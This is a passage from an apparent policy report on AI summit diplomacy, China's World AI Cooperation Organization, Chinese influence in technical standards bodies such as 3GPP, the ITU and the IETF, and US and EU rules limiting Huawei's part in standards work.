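South Korea and Britain divided the second summit in a similar way in May 2024. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met online, without China. They issued the Seoul Declaration and backed cooperation between their AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. China joined the ministers' meeting on the second day but did not sign the resulting statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the 16 that made separate safety promises in Seoul.

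China's missing signature may not have been a protest against the leaders' meeting, since Beijing had already signed the Bletchley text despite a similar division and went on to sign at the next two summits.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. They tried out joint testing, partly to learn why different laboratories got different results from the same model. China was not a member, and in February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

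That month, at the third summit in Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that about 60 countries, including China, endorsed. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. JD Vance, the US vice-president, warned other governments in his speech against excessive regulation and against working with authoritarian regimes. Both China and the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later.

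The scientific report that ministers ordered at Bletchley became the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 30 governments, including China's, nominated experts to advise on it, so it is one of the few summit products that both Chinese and Western specialists have contributed to over several years. The United States backed the first full edition but not the second.

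The UN's scientific panel does similar work with a wider mandate from governments. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. Two are Chinese and two are American, although the United States voted against the panel. Neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue deals with military AI, one of the subjects on which rivals trust each other least.

| Forum | Who took part | What they shared | Result |
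|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, open sessions (November 2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States | General views on risk | Declaration; plan for a scientific report |
| Bletchley Park, testing session | G7 countries, the EU, Australia, Singapore, South Korea; not China | Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreement with nine developers |
| Seoul, leaders (May 2024) | Ten countries and the EU; not China | Plans for their safety institutes | Seoul Declaration |
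| Seoul, ministers (May 2024) | 27 countries and the EU signed; China attended but did not sign | General views on severe risks | Ministerial statement |
| Safety institutes' network (from November 2024) | Nine countries and the EU, including the United States; not China | Testing methods | Joint test exercises |
| *International AI Safety Report* (from 2024) | Experts nominated by about 30 governments, including China's | Mostly published research | Two full editions; the United States did not back the second |
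| Paris (February 2025) | About 60 countries signed, including China; the United States and Britain refused | General aims | Statement on inclusive AI |
| New Delhi (February 2026) | 86 countries and two organisations, including China and the United States | Voluntary initiatives | Declaration |
| UN panel and Dialogue (first session July 2026) | 40 experts; all governments may attend the Dialogue | Evidence and national policies | First panel report; no power to make rules |
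| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | 38 countries by November, including China and Russia; not the United States | Training, technology and work on standards | Founding agreement; China the first to ratify |

As the table shows, China took part in every open forum and in none of the small Western ones. The small groups also shared the more sensitive material. But leaving China out did not by itself produce firm commitments, since the Bletchley testing agreement was voluntary.

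### The organisation in Shanghai

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. For a year no country formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). On 16 July 2026 China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China's legislature had become the first to approve ratification, Xinhua reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

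A council makes WAICO's decisions and a secretariat carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China. SESEC listed the 37 countries that had signed by early August. Sixteen were in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia). SESEC repeated a Chinese estimate that they covered nearly half of the world's land and people. Their populations add up to about 40 per cent of the world's, and China accounts for well over a third of that total.

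WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although its founders promise to support the UN's work. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that he called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi Jinping had launched in 2023 and warned that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. His presence gave Beijing some of the UN's legitimacy for a body in which the UN has no formal authority.

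The members' plans include aligning technical standards, making AI systems compatible and supporting open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Chinese officials have said more about practical help. China has offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places, and Xi has promised regional cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system. For a government with few computer scientists and no prospect of building its own frontier model, this help is more useful than taking part in discussions of model testing.

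Specialists disagree about how much WAICO will change. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the Slovak Asian studies institute CEIAS, Veronika Blablová says it mostly brings together projects that China was already running with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. Michael Caster, of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, thinks WAICO matters even if it never replaces existing forums, because it can train officials and make state control of information seem normal. Its members could then promote the same ideas at the UN.

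Neither forecast has been tested much, since WAICO had not settled its leadership by August 2026. Blablová's description better fits the early promises, most of which concern training and equipment. But she and Caster agree that China may gain a more reliable group of supporters for its positions at the UN, and WAICO could achieve that without publishing any standards.

### Did exclusion push China to build its own forum?

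Chinese commentators have complained about exclusion since before the Bletchley summit. Days before it opened, Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that observers doubted it would achieve much because its agenda was "tinted with exclusiveness". After WAICO's launch, a Chinese research institute contrasted it with an American approach built on export controls and exclusive small groups, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. Resentment at exclusion is clearly part of how China presents WAICO, but that does not show that the divided summits led to its creation.

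The timing makes that explanation less likely. Xi launched his Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before any Chinese delegate arrived at Bletchley Park. It already contained the ideas that SESEC identifies as the groundwork for WAICO, such as respect for national sovereignty and AI as a public good under the UN. The day before the launch, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Chinese officials had begun work on the initiative before then, but the chip controls had already been in place for a year and were a much larger grievance than a closed session at a conference.

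Exclusion may still have turned an initiative on paper into an organisation with a headquarters. WAICO's membership offers a partial test. If the divided agenda at Bletchley had driven countries to Shanghai, many of those confined to the open sessions should have joined WAICO. Of the 37 members on SESEC's list, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had been at Bletchley. The other 33 governments may have had many reasons to sign, but the narrow guest list probably mattered more to them than how Sunak had arranged the second day.

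China did stay engaged. It sent officials to all four summits, signed three of the declarations, nominated experts to the scientific report and voted for the UN panel. At the UN in 2024, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries to use the technology. Bill Drexel, the American defence analyst who had been sceptical about Bletchley, told Henshall that US diplomats often complained that China put its wider rivalry with the United States ahead of common concerns, such as space debris and biological risks. China's participation is poor evidence against that complaint, because it did not require Beijing to give up anything important.

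Sunak's two alternatives would probably have done worse. If he had kept China out, as some MPs wanted, the second-largest AI power would not have signed the declaration, and Chinese experts might never have joined the scientific report. If he had admitted China to every session, the companies and the American government would probably not have discussed access to unreleased models. Dividing the agenda kept both sets of talks going with few drawbacks, and it probably contributed only slightly to the creation of WAICO. He could have reduced the resentment further by inviting more developing countries to the open sessions, where their presence would have put no secrets at risk.

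Washington has since considered a much stricter kind of exclusion. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding group for securing supplies of chips, minerals and AI technology, which had 25 signatories by August 2026. The State Department then drafted a letter warning 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both the American coalition and a competing one. The draft read: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." ChinaTechNews reported that the letter did not name China or WAICO and that the department had not sent it by 19 August.

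At Bletchley, a country could attend the like-minded session and still join China in the ministers' session, but under the letter, governments would have to choose. Requiring a choice would make sense for a group like CoCom, whose members shared secrets and could veto one another's exports. Pax Silica's members have accepted no such obligations. But the group is partly meant to deny China resources, so a member that also works closely with Beijing could undermine it.

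Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, according to the Reuters report *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). American officials see it as a potential source of critical minerals, but it borders China, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, travelled to Shanghai to praise WAICO. Washington may lose the chance to secure those minerals if it forces Kazakhstan to choose between the two groups.

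## Whether a rival can bend a technical standard to its advantage

A government can shape technical rules through its companies, which sit beside foreign competitors in existing standards bodies. Western officials have worried for years that China uses those seats unfairly. In 2019 Christopher Krebs, then head of the US cybersecurity agency, testified to senators about Huawei's growing number of leadership posts, which American officials feared might produce standards that hurt American companies. Baron and Kanevskaia (2023), in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, examined whether standards bodies could resist such pressure.

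### Hard bargaining and undue influence

A company has good reason to promote its own design in a working group, because competitors may have to pay for a licence if the group adopts something the company has patented. Self-interest is therefore no sign of undue influence, which is power over a standard gained by means other than the technical merit of a proposal. Baron and Kanevskaia similarly distinguish between members, who may promote their designs as hard as they like, and the organisation and the people who run it, who may not take sides.

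In a well-known American case, a company misused a technical standard against a rival without any help from a government. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller, which made safety devices for boilers, lost a customer to a newcomer called Hydrolevel. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the national boiler code. He helped to draft a question for the committee, and its chairman wrote a reply implying that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the reply to customers. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which published the code, liable.

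Some Chinese conduct that critics complain about is harder to classify. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (United States Studies Centre, 2024) reports that the Chinese state has offered companies tax credits or subsidies based on how many experts they send or proposals they submit. Paying for attendance does little harm because the experts still have to persuade everyone else, and Washington now plans incentives of its own. Paying for each proposal is worse because it rewards companies for swamping a committee with weak ones. Ordering companies to vote together regardless of a proposal's merit would clearly be undue influence.

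*Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* (2021), a review by the Washington think tank ITIF, gives a possible example of such voting. In 2016 3GPP was choosing error-correcting codes for 5G, which let a phone repair data damaged in transmission. The Chinese computer company Lenovo first voted for the code that the American chip company Qualcomm preferred, then for Huawei's choice in a later round. 3GPP adopted Qualcomm's preferred code for data and Huawei's for control signals. In 2018, after Chinese internet users had called Lenovo's first vote unpatriotic, its founder wrote that Chinese companies "should be united". ITIF took him to mean that China's interests came before Lenovo's. But he wrote this two years after the votes, so it is weak evidence that anyone had instructed Lenovo in 2016.

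### Four kinds of standards body

A working group's chair manages its work and usually decides whether members have reached consensus, so the post is an obvious target for anyone who wants to steer a standard. Baron and Kanevskaia sort standards bodies into four models that differ in who votes and who picks the chairs.

In the first model, used by ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the ITU, countries send national delegations and have equal votes. A determined state would therefore try to win other countries' votes, perhaps by offering poorer ones loans or equipment. Baron and Kanevskaia call this model "extremely prone to lobbying". China has signed memorandums promoting its standards with countries in its Belt and Road investment programme. ITIF thought enough of these memorandums might sway votes, but did not show that they had. The ITU limits study-group chairs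 to two terms and considers geography when it appoints them, which makes it harder for one country to keep a post.

3GPP follows the second model, a partnership of regional organisations through which companies join. A company can gain votes by enrolling its subsidiaries. Teleanu found that in October 2021 Huawei had 12 memberships and Ericsson, its Swedish competitor, had 11. A state could also tell all its companies to vote as a bloc. ITIF counted 710 members in 2021. Of these, 128 had joined through China's organisation, and another ten were Chinese companies that had joined through Europe's. If all 138 voted together, they would have 19 per cent of the votes at full turnout.

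A 3GPP proposal needs 71 per cent of the votes cast, so opponents can block it with just over 29 per cent. The Chinese bloc would reach that share if fewer than about 476 members voted, but it could pass a proposal alone only if fewer than about 195 did. Blocking a proposal is therefore much more realistic than passing one alone, and low turnout among other members makes both easier. Formal votes on technical questions are rare. Members elect chairs by secret ballot, and a chair's successor should come from a different region and a different group of companies. A group can dismiss a chair who performs badly.

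Professional associations are the third model. The 802.11 group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) writes the standards behind Wi-Fi. Its members vote as individuals, and a simple majority elects the chair. A company with a large travel budget could send enough employees to swing an election, without subsidiaries or government support.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is the main example of the fourth model, a loose group of individual experts. It takes no formal votes, so a rival would try to influence the chair's judgement of whether the group agrees. Senior officers called area directors appoint the chairs, and a committee drawn by lot from volunteers selects the directors. A company could fill the volunteer pool with its employees, but no more than two of the committee's ten voting members may come from one employer. Some participants have accused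 IETF chairs of favouring their own companies' designs. In the cases Baron and Kanevskaia describe, the appeal bodies found no evidence of a conflict of interest. Baron and Kanevskaia see this as a sign of how much the IETF trusts its chairs, but it may also mean that bias is hard to prove.

In all four models, nobody can easily check whether the chairs set their employers' wishes aside, as the rules require. This is a weakness because most chairs are volunteers employed by companies with a stake in the result.

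### How many Chinese engineers, and how many Chinese chairs

Baron and Kanevskaia compared attendance with leadership in 3GPP, IEEE 802.11 and the IETF. The Chinese share of attendees had risen in all three, although Western participants were still a large majority. The Chinese share of working-group chairs was well below that of attendees, so any attempt by Beijing to take over these bodies through their chairs had made little progress.

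Huawei had come to send more attendees than any other organization to each of the three standards bodies, which no company had done before. Western engineers worked for many employers, while a large share of Chinese engineers worked for Huawei. Huawei also held more chair positions than its attendance would predict, but so did other large companies. Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm held many posts at 3GPP, and the American company Cisco led at the IETF.

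The gap between Chinese attendance and Chinese leadership may not last, because experience in standards work best predicted who became a chair. Huawei's people attended more regularly than anyone else's, and the company had hired far more experienced participants than its competitors. Teleanu found that Chinese organisations held 36 per cent of leadership posts at 3GPP in October 2021, up from 19 per cent in 2017. Her count includes vice-chairs, which Baron and Kanevskaia's does not, so the two findings are compatible.

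According to ITIF, Huawei had submitted 19,473 contributions on 5G to 3GPP by 2019, compared with Ericsson's 15,072. 3GPP approved 30 per cent of Huawei's and 34 per cent of Ericsson's, so submitting more did not make Huawei's contributions more likely to succeed. These figures are a rough guide at best, because an approved contribution can be anything from a small edit to a central part of the design. ITIF concluded that China did not have outsized influence at 3GPP, but warned that this might change and that smaller bodies with weaker rules might be easier to capture.

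The table compares 3GPP with the other main bodies, using the latest figures from the United States Studies Centre and Teleanu. A secretariat runs an ISO or IEC committee, a convenor leads one of its working groups, and an ITU rapporteur leads work on a particular question.

| Body | Chinese participation | Chinese leadership |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | 763 committees (2024), more than any major Western country | 373 secretariats and convenors (2023), the third-highest total |
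| IEC | 195 of 216 committees (2024) | 15 secretariats (2024); Germany 38, United States 27 |
| ITU standards branch | 55 per cent of yearly contributions (2021) | 89 rapporteurs (2021); United States 16 |
| 3GPP | 19 per cent of members (2021) | 36 per cent of chairs and vice-chairs (2021); United States 21 per cent |
| IETF | 13 per cent of document authors (2021); United States 44 per cent | 3 per cent of working-group chairs (2021); United States 56 per cent |

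China's leadership role in ISO has grown steeply since 1998, when it held only 21 leadership posts. China Daily (2025) reported that ISO's secretary-general, Sergio Mujica, told an event in Qingdao in July 2025 that about 99 per cent of ISO's technical committees included Chinese experts and that China led around 10 per cent. Most of the recent growth is in the lower posts. China's market regulator said that Chinese experts became convenors 486 times during the five-year plan that began in 2021, while China took on only 26 new secretariats, according to GMT8 Press' *During the "Fourteenth Five-Year Plan" period, China took the lead* (2025).

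China can also get standards published without running the committee responsible for them. In 2021 it held no secretariat in the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, which covers AI and cloud computing. Yet it led work on 69 of that committee's standards between 2021 and mid-2025, up from 32 in the previous five years, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC28 Plenary Meeting* (2025).

The United States Studies Centre found that China had fewer leadership posts in ISO and the IEC than its patents and scientific papers would suggest, while Germany had more. The centre acknowledges that subsidies may inflate China's output of both. But members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held 84 per cent of ISO's leadership posts in 2023, so China was far from controlling the organisation.

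The ITU is the exception. From 2001 to 2004, Americans held 60 rapporteur posts in its standards branch and China held three. Western companies then reduced their involvement, and Chinese companies took their place. ITIF was not worried, since the ITU seeks general agreement and had more American members than Chinese ones. But in a study commissioned by the US standards agency, American companies said that ITU groups received dozens of low-quality proposals, and that Chinese influence was more effective there than in ISO or the IEC. The companies' complaint seems more persuasive than ITIF's count of members, because members who rarely attend can hardly object to a bad proposal.

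### Three disputes at the ITU

Governments have argued for years about whether the ITU should have a larger role in running the internet. In December 2012 its members met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telephone and data traffic. Russia, China and several Arab states proposed giving governments equal rights to manage internet names, numbers and addresses. Private and non-profit bodies, many of them American, did this work. The United States, Britain and their allies objected that the change would put the internet under state control and make censorship easier. European telephone companies proposed that, under the same treaty, internet companies would pay for the traffic they sent.

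The Russian group withdrew its proposal, and the European companies' plan also failed. The remaining text had articles on network security and unwanted bulk messages, and an attached resolution encouraged governments to discuss the internet at the ITU. A dispute over a reference to states' right of access to telecommunications ended in a vote of 77 to 33, although the conference was supposed to work by consensus. China and Russia were among the 89 countries that signed the treaty, while the United States, Britain and the EU's members were among the 55 that did not. The majority gained little by outvoting the other states, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it.

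Giving each country one vote does not always favour authoritarian governments. In October 2024 Russia blocked European and North American candidates for posts in ITU study groups because their governments supported Ukraine and opposed Russia's candidates, so the members voted. DNSRF's *WTSA-24* reports that Western candidates received 82 of 92 votes on average and won every post they sought, while Russian candidates averaged 42 of 94 and won none. DNSRF, a research group that favours a limited ITU role in the internet, had not expected so clear a result.

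The argument about the internet reopened in September 2019, when Huawei, two Chinese state-owned phone companies and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to consider designing a new network to replace today's internet or run beside it. Huawei called the proposal "New IP" and described addresses of variable length, packets that carried instructions for the equipment along their route, and many separate networks joined by gateways. It did not submit a finished standard, and critics had to work out much of the design from presentations.

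The IETF, which maintains the existing internet protocols, replied that it could solve the same problems by improving them. Several European governments objected to the cost and the duplicated work. Other critics thought the design would let equipment along the route see who was doing what. The design also included a "shut-off protocol", which Huawei said was meant to help a network under attack request an end to the hostile traffic. Two ITU study groups considered follow-up proposals but could not agree to work on them. The original proposal had failed by the end of 2021, although parts of it kept reappearing under other names.

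Huawei broke no written rule. It presented the idea openly at the ITU and discussed it at IETF meetings. Opponents worried about the choice of forum, because work at the ITU would have given governments a vote on questions that individual engineers settle at the IETF. A company may prefer one forum for commercial reasons, but its choice can still benefit a government that wants more control. Opponents were not entirely consistent. Teleanu points out that a European standards body was working on another network design incompatible with the current internet, which attracted almost no attention.

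China Telecom's facial recognition proposal, also from 2019, was much more specific. It listed what a surveillance system should be able to do, such as compare faces in a video with those in a database. Its examples included finding suspects, checking hotel guests and tracing the movements of someone who often appeared in a shopping centre. Critics, especially European governments, warned that such systems could sort people by race or skin colour. They also argued that legislators, not engineers, should decide when the police may use them.

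The proposal started on a fast route, under which a text can pass if nobody comments in time. In June 2020 the ITU moved it to a slower route with stricter approval, as several governments had wanted, and in April 2021 the members dropped it. A Huawei employee chaired the study group at the time, so even a friendly chair could not get a proposal approved when enough governments opposed it.

Less conspicuous proposals did better. Teleanu found 33 surveillance projects in the ITU's standards branch between 2017 and 2021, all led by editors from Chinese organisations. By November 2021, members had approved 15 and dropped two. Objectors had stopped the facial recognition proposal, which had an alarming title, but similar functions passed in other proposals. One approved text describes searching large amounts of video for a person by face, clothing colour or body shape.

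Influence over ITU standards may matter most outside the West, since some African and Asian governments turn them into regulations. Huawei has also kept its influence in this field. According to ITU's *SG21*, a Huawei employee chairs the successor to the facial recognition group until 2028, and a British official is one of the vice-chairs.

### WAPI and China's complaint against the incumbents

Chinese companies can reasonably object that Western ones arrived first and still hold most of the chair positions outside the ITU. Baron and Kanevskaia found some support for this complaint at 3GPP, where working for an EU company seemed to improve a person's chance of becoming a chair, despite the rules on regional balance. The longest-running test of China's complaint is WAPI, a Chinese security system for Wi-Fi.

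Early Wi-Fi encryption was easy to break. In 2001 China set up a group to develop an alternative, WAPI, while the IEEE worked on its own replacement, 802.11i. WAPI was meant to make a laptop and the access point it connects to prove their identities to each other. In November 2003 the Chinese government announced that from December nobody could make, import or sell Wi-Fi equipment in China without WAPI. Its encryption method was a state secret that only 11 Chinese companies could use. Gao (2008) recounts in *WAPI* that foreign manufacturers had to reach an agreement with one of these companies, many of which were their competitors.

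Intel refused to make WAPI chips, and three US cabinet members wrote to Beijing. In April 2004 China suspended the WAPI requirement indefinitely. In return, the United States promised to ease some export restrictions and support China's wish for "market economy" status in the World Trade Organization. Both governments used means other than technical merit, with China offering market access as a reward for adopting WAPI and Washington bargaining over trade to stop it.

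China then took WAPI to ISO and the IEC. The committee was due to discuss it alongside 802.11i at a meeting in Florida in November 2004, but US officials had refused visas to three of the five Chinese experts. The members agreed on a special meeting in Frankfurt the following February. The organisers took WAPI off the agenda there on procedural grounds, and the Chinese delegation walked out.

Both proposals went to a ballot that ended in March 2006. WAPI won the support of 22 per cent of the voting members and 802.11i won 86 per cent, InformationWeek reported. Some national bodies wrote that China had developed WAPI behind closed doors, that it did not work with existing Wi-Fi and that its security algorithms were still undisclosed. IEEE 802 (2005), the committee responsible for Wi-Fi, had objected that nobody could build compatible equipment from a text that left out the cipher. China published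 the cipher in January 2006, when the ballot was already under way.

The Chinese standards group called the result unacceptable. It said it had 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE had misled voters, and it blamed Intel's dominance of wireless standards, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. Some voters complained of intense lobbying, and the IEEE had circulated detailed arguments against WAPI. But circulating technical arguments is a normal part of a contest over a standard, and China could answer them during the five-month ballot.

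China had good reason to complain about how the committee treated WAPI in 2004 and 2005, because it could not defend its proposal properly when the host government kept out most of its experts. It had a much weaker case against the ballot result. The visa refusals cannot explain why so many national bodies rejected a text with a secret cipher more than a year later. Voters also could not easily forget that China had tried to make foreign companies depend on their Chinese competitors.

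China also objected to the IEEE's control over the Wi-Fi standard after the vote. The China National Body's *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008) disputed the IEEE's claim that only it had the "organizational memory" to revise the standard. China argued that ISO's members could revise it too, and that the IEEE could share what it knew. The objection is fair, because countries vote on a text that an American-based association controls. But the arrangement also has a practical basis, since two organisations editing the same standard might produce incompatible versions.

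China was still objecting in 2022, when ISO and the IEC were adopting a newer version of the Wi-Fi standard. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group (2022) rejected most of China's comments in a written response to the ballot. China wanted access points and devices to verify each other directly, and the group replied that the standard already allowed this. But it accepted that a lost message could leave two devices out of sync, and promised to fix the problem. The convenor of the relevant ISO and IEC working group had an email address at IWNCOMM, the Chinese company behind WAPI, but his post did not give China control of the text. China had more success inside the IEEE, where the Wi-Fi group approved an amendment in 2018 to support Chinese radio frequencies.

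## What happens when distrusted companies are shut out of standards work

A government that fears a rival's influence over a standard may keep the rival's companies out of the work on it. The United States did this to Huawei in 2019, mostly by accident, and spent the next five years writing exceptions. The European Commission proposed such a ban in January 2026, and European standards bodies soon objected.

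### When talking counts as exporting

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List. The resulting licence requirement covered technology as well as goods. According to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which keeps the list, "technology" can take any form, including written or oral communication.

Standards meetings consist largely of such communication. Suppose an American engineer tells a working group that her company's design will save battery power, and a Huawei engineer asks how it copes with a weak signal. If the answer is in a published paper, she can give it, because the export rules do not cover published information. If it comes from unpublished laboratory work, she might be exporting without a licence. Because she has only a few seconds to decide whether to answer, her company's lawyers would probably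 prefer that she not attend.

Six days after the listing, the department issued a temporary licence for some dealings with Huawei, including those necessary to develop 5G standards in a recognised body. The licence was meant to help, but it made the uncertainty worse because companies then wondered whether work on any other standard had become illegal.

In June more than two dozen American consortia (industry groups that write specifications outside the formal standards bodies) asked the department for a clear exemption. They included the HDMI Forum, which covers video cables, and the NFC Forum, which covers contactless payments. Hill reported in *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions* that some consortia had suspended Huawei and others had limited it to non-technical activities. In late May the IEEE had stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals, but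 it reversed the decision within days.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States in ISO, told the department that nothing had changed. ISO does not require committee members to keep their discussions confidential, so ANSI regarded the information as public and outside the export rules. This reading was sensible, but it relied on guidance about sanctions that a different agency had written in 2012 and 2015, so a cautious lawyer could still advise a client to keep quiet.

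In August 2019 the bureau dropped the 5G clause from the temporary licence, saying that existing rules already allowed such work. It also posted an opinion on its website about published information, which it withdrew ten months later when it issued a formal rule.

### The exceptions of 2020, 2022 and 2024

The June 2020 rule let companies share certain technology with Huawei and its listed affiliates without a licence if the purpose was to write or revise a standard. It covered technology too ordinary to appear on the US control list and technology controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Clears Way for U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage* described the rule as a return to the position before Huawei was listed. Companies still needed a licence to share more sensitive technology, or to share any technology with Huawei for commercial purposes.

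The bureau received 22 comments on the rule. All were broadly supportive, but most said that the uncertainty remained because the exception covered only Huawei. By then the Entity List included many other Chinese organisations. An American engineer could answer a question from Huawei but perhaps not the same question from an engineer at another listed company. The exception also applied only in a "standards organization", which the rule defined in a way that suited established bodies such as 3GPP.

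In August 2021, the Finnish network equipment company Nokia stopped making technical contributions to the O-RAN Alliance, a young group that writes specifications to let mobile operators combine radio parts from different suppliers. Light Reading (2022) reported that Nokia appeared worried about three other members, all Chinese and under various US restrictions. Nokia has a large American business, and US rules can still apply to American technology after a foreign company acquires it.

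The 2020 exception offered Nokia little reassurance. None of the three restricted Chinese members was Huawei, and the alliance probably did not count as a standards organisation, because its five founding operators, including China Mobile, had vetoes. Nokia resumed work within weeks, after the alliance promised more transparency and possibly after American officials privately reassured the company. American policymakers had wanted the alliance to succeed, since its specifications might create competitors to Huawei. Yet American trade rules had led Nokia, one of Huawei's two main competitors, to suspend its work, while the restricted Chinese members could keep attending.

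In September 2022 the bureau replaced its definition of a qualifying organisation with a definition of "standards-related activity". The new rule allowed work without a licence on any standard that the participants intended to publish, whichever group did it, and covered all organisations on the Entity List. It also added software and encryption, as CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* explains. Almost every communications standard has security features that depend on encryption. Conversations outside the standards work still needed a licence.

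The bureau had also changed its mind about the risks, writing that giving up American leadership in standards was a greater threat than releasing some low-level technology to listed organisations. John Strand, a Danish telecoms consultant, called the rule "great news for all the Chinese and Russian companies" in the O-RAN Alliance. One Russian member, the Skoltech university in Moscow, had been added to the Entity List only a month earlier because of its ties to the Russian military. Strand had a point, since a listed member gets early access to explanations that never appear in the final document. But the exception excluded most sensitive technology, and Skoltech could read the published standard anyway.

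The 2022 rule lifted only the licence requirements that came from the Entity List. Companies still had to check other parts of the export regulations, which restrict particular users and uses. The department's third rule, in July 2024, placed qualifying releases for a standard outside the scope of the regulations, so companies no longer had to work out which other licence requirements might apply.

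The harm to American companies in these years is hard to measure. The bureau stated that uncertainty had made them limit their participation in areas critical to national security. Its evidence came largely from those who wanted looser rules, since associations and industry organisations wrote 18 of the 22 comments. Huawei remained one of the largest contributors to 3GPP. The Entity List put more pressure on American participants than on Huawei, because the US government could restrict what American companies said at a meeting but could not remove Huawei from an international body.

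### Reserving the votes in Europe

The EU began with a milder measure. The EU recognises three organisations that can write standards in support of its laws. In two of them, CEN and CENELEC, national standards bodies vote. In the third, ETSI, companies join directly, and larger companies have more votes. ETSI has more than 900 member organisations from 64 countries, and the Commission worried that foreign companies could decide what counted as compliance with European law.

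Regulation 2022/2480, adopted in December 2022, reserved the main decisions on standards requested by the European Commission for the national standards bodies of the EU and the other European Economic Area countries. Only these bodies may accept a request or approve the finished standard, according to Help Net Security's *EU cybersecurity standards are at risk if supplier ban passes*. Huawei could still propose text and argue for it in the working group.

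This arrangement keeps a foreign company's expertise while denying it the final vote. It protects well against a company that wins by outvoting others. It is less useful for catching a weakness the drafters missed, because the national bodies depend on experts from the same industry to read hundreds of pages of technical text.

### The ban in the 2026 Cybersecurity Act proposal

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed a replacement for the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act. Most of the proposal deals with certifying products, strengthening the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), and removing risky equipment from critical networks. The ban on standards work is in Article 100(4)(a) of the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

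Under the proposed Cybersecurity Act 2.0, the European Commission would first designate a country as a cybersecurity concern. Suppliers established in that country, or with certain ties to it, would then become "high-risk suppliers" (Van den Bossche, 2026, *Preliminary Thoughts on the European Commission Proposal for the Cybersecurity Act 2.0*). They could no longer help draft, assess or decide on the cybersecurity standards that the Commission requests from ETSI, CEN and CENELEC, or be consulted on them. Huawei's engineers could presumably still work on 5G radio signals in 3GPP, whose members choose their own projects.

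The Commission argued that cyberattacks had surged and that political risks in technology supply chains had grown, according to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*. It wanted to judge suppliers by the government behind them as well as by the quality of their products. *Draft CSA2*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, lists some of the tests for a country: whether its laws make companies report security flaws to the state in advance, whether courts offer a remedy, and whether the state supports or tolerates hackers.

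China was the obvious target. Since 2021 it has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them, which could give state hackers time to use a flaw before anyone fixes it. Experts drafting a security standard also discuss weaknesses that are not yet public. If the EU thinks Beijing can compel a company to misuse its equipment, it has some reason to worry about what the company's engineers hear and propose in a drafting group.

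Still, a good reason to remove a company's equipment does not necessarily justify banning the company from a standards committee. Every competitor can read and criticise a standard before approval, unlike the code in a Huawei mast, so accepting a supplier's help with a standard takes much less trust than installing its equipment.

### The objections from standards bodies and Beijing

ETSI (2026) published its response on 15 April. Help Net Security reported that ETSI objected mainly to EU law containing a general ban on participation. ETSI preferred to restrict companies case by case under its own rules, and it thought the 2022 reforms already protected it against undue influence. It has an institutional interest here, because it competes for members and for the adoption of its standards abroad, but its practical objections may still be valid.

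One objection was that a company shut out in Europe could keep working at ISO, the IEC and the ITU, and so help to write the international version of the same standard. DIN, the German standards body, warned in *Standardisation for the Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) of uncertainty wherever European and international bodies had different rules on participation. CEN and CENELEC often adopt an international standard as a European one instead of writing their own. If Huawei had helped to draft the international text, the EU would have to accept the company's work after all or pay for a separate European text, which would make European products harder to sell elsewhere.

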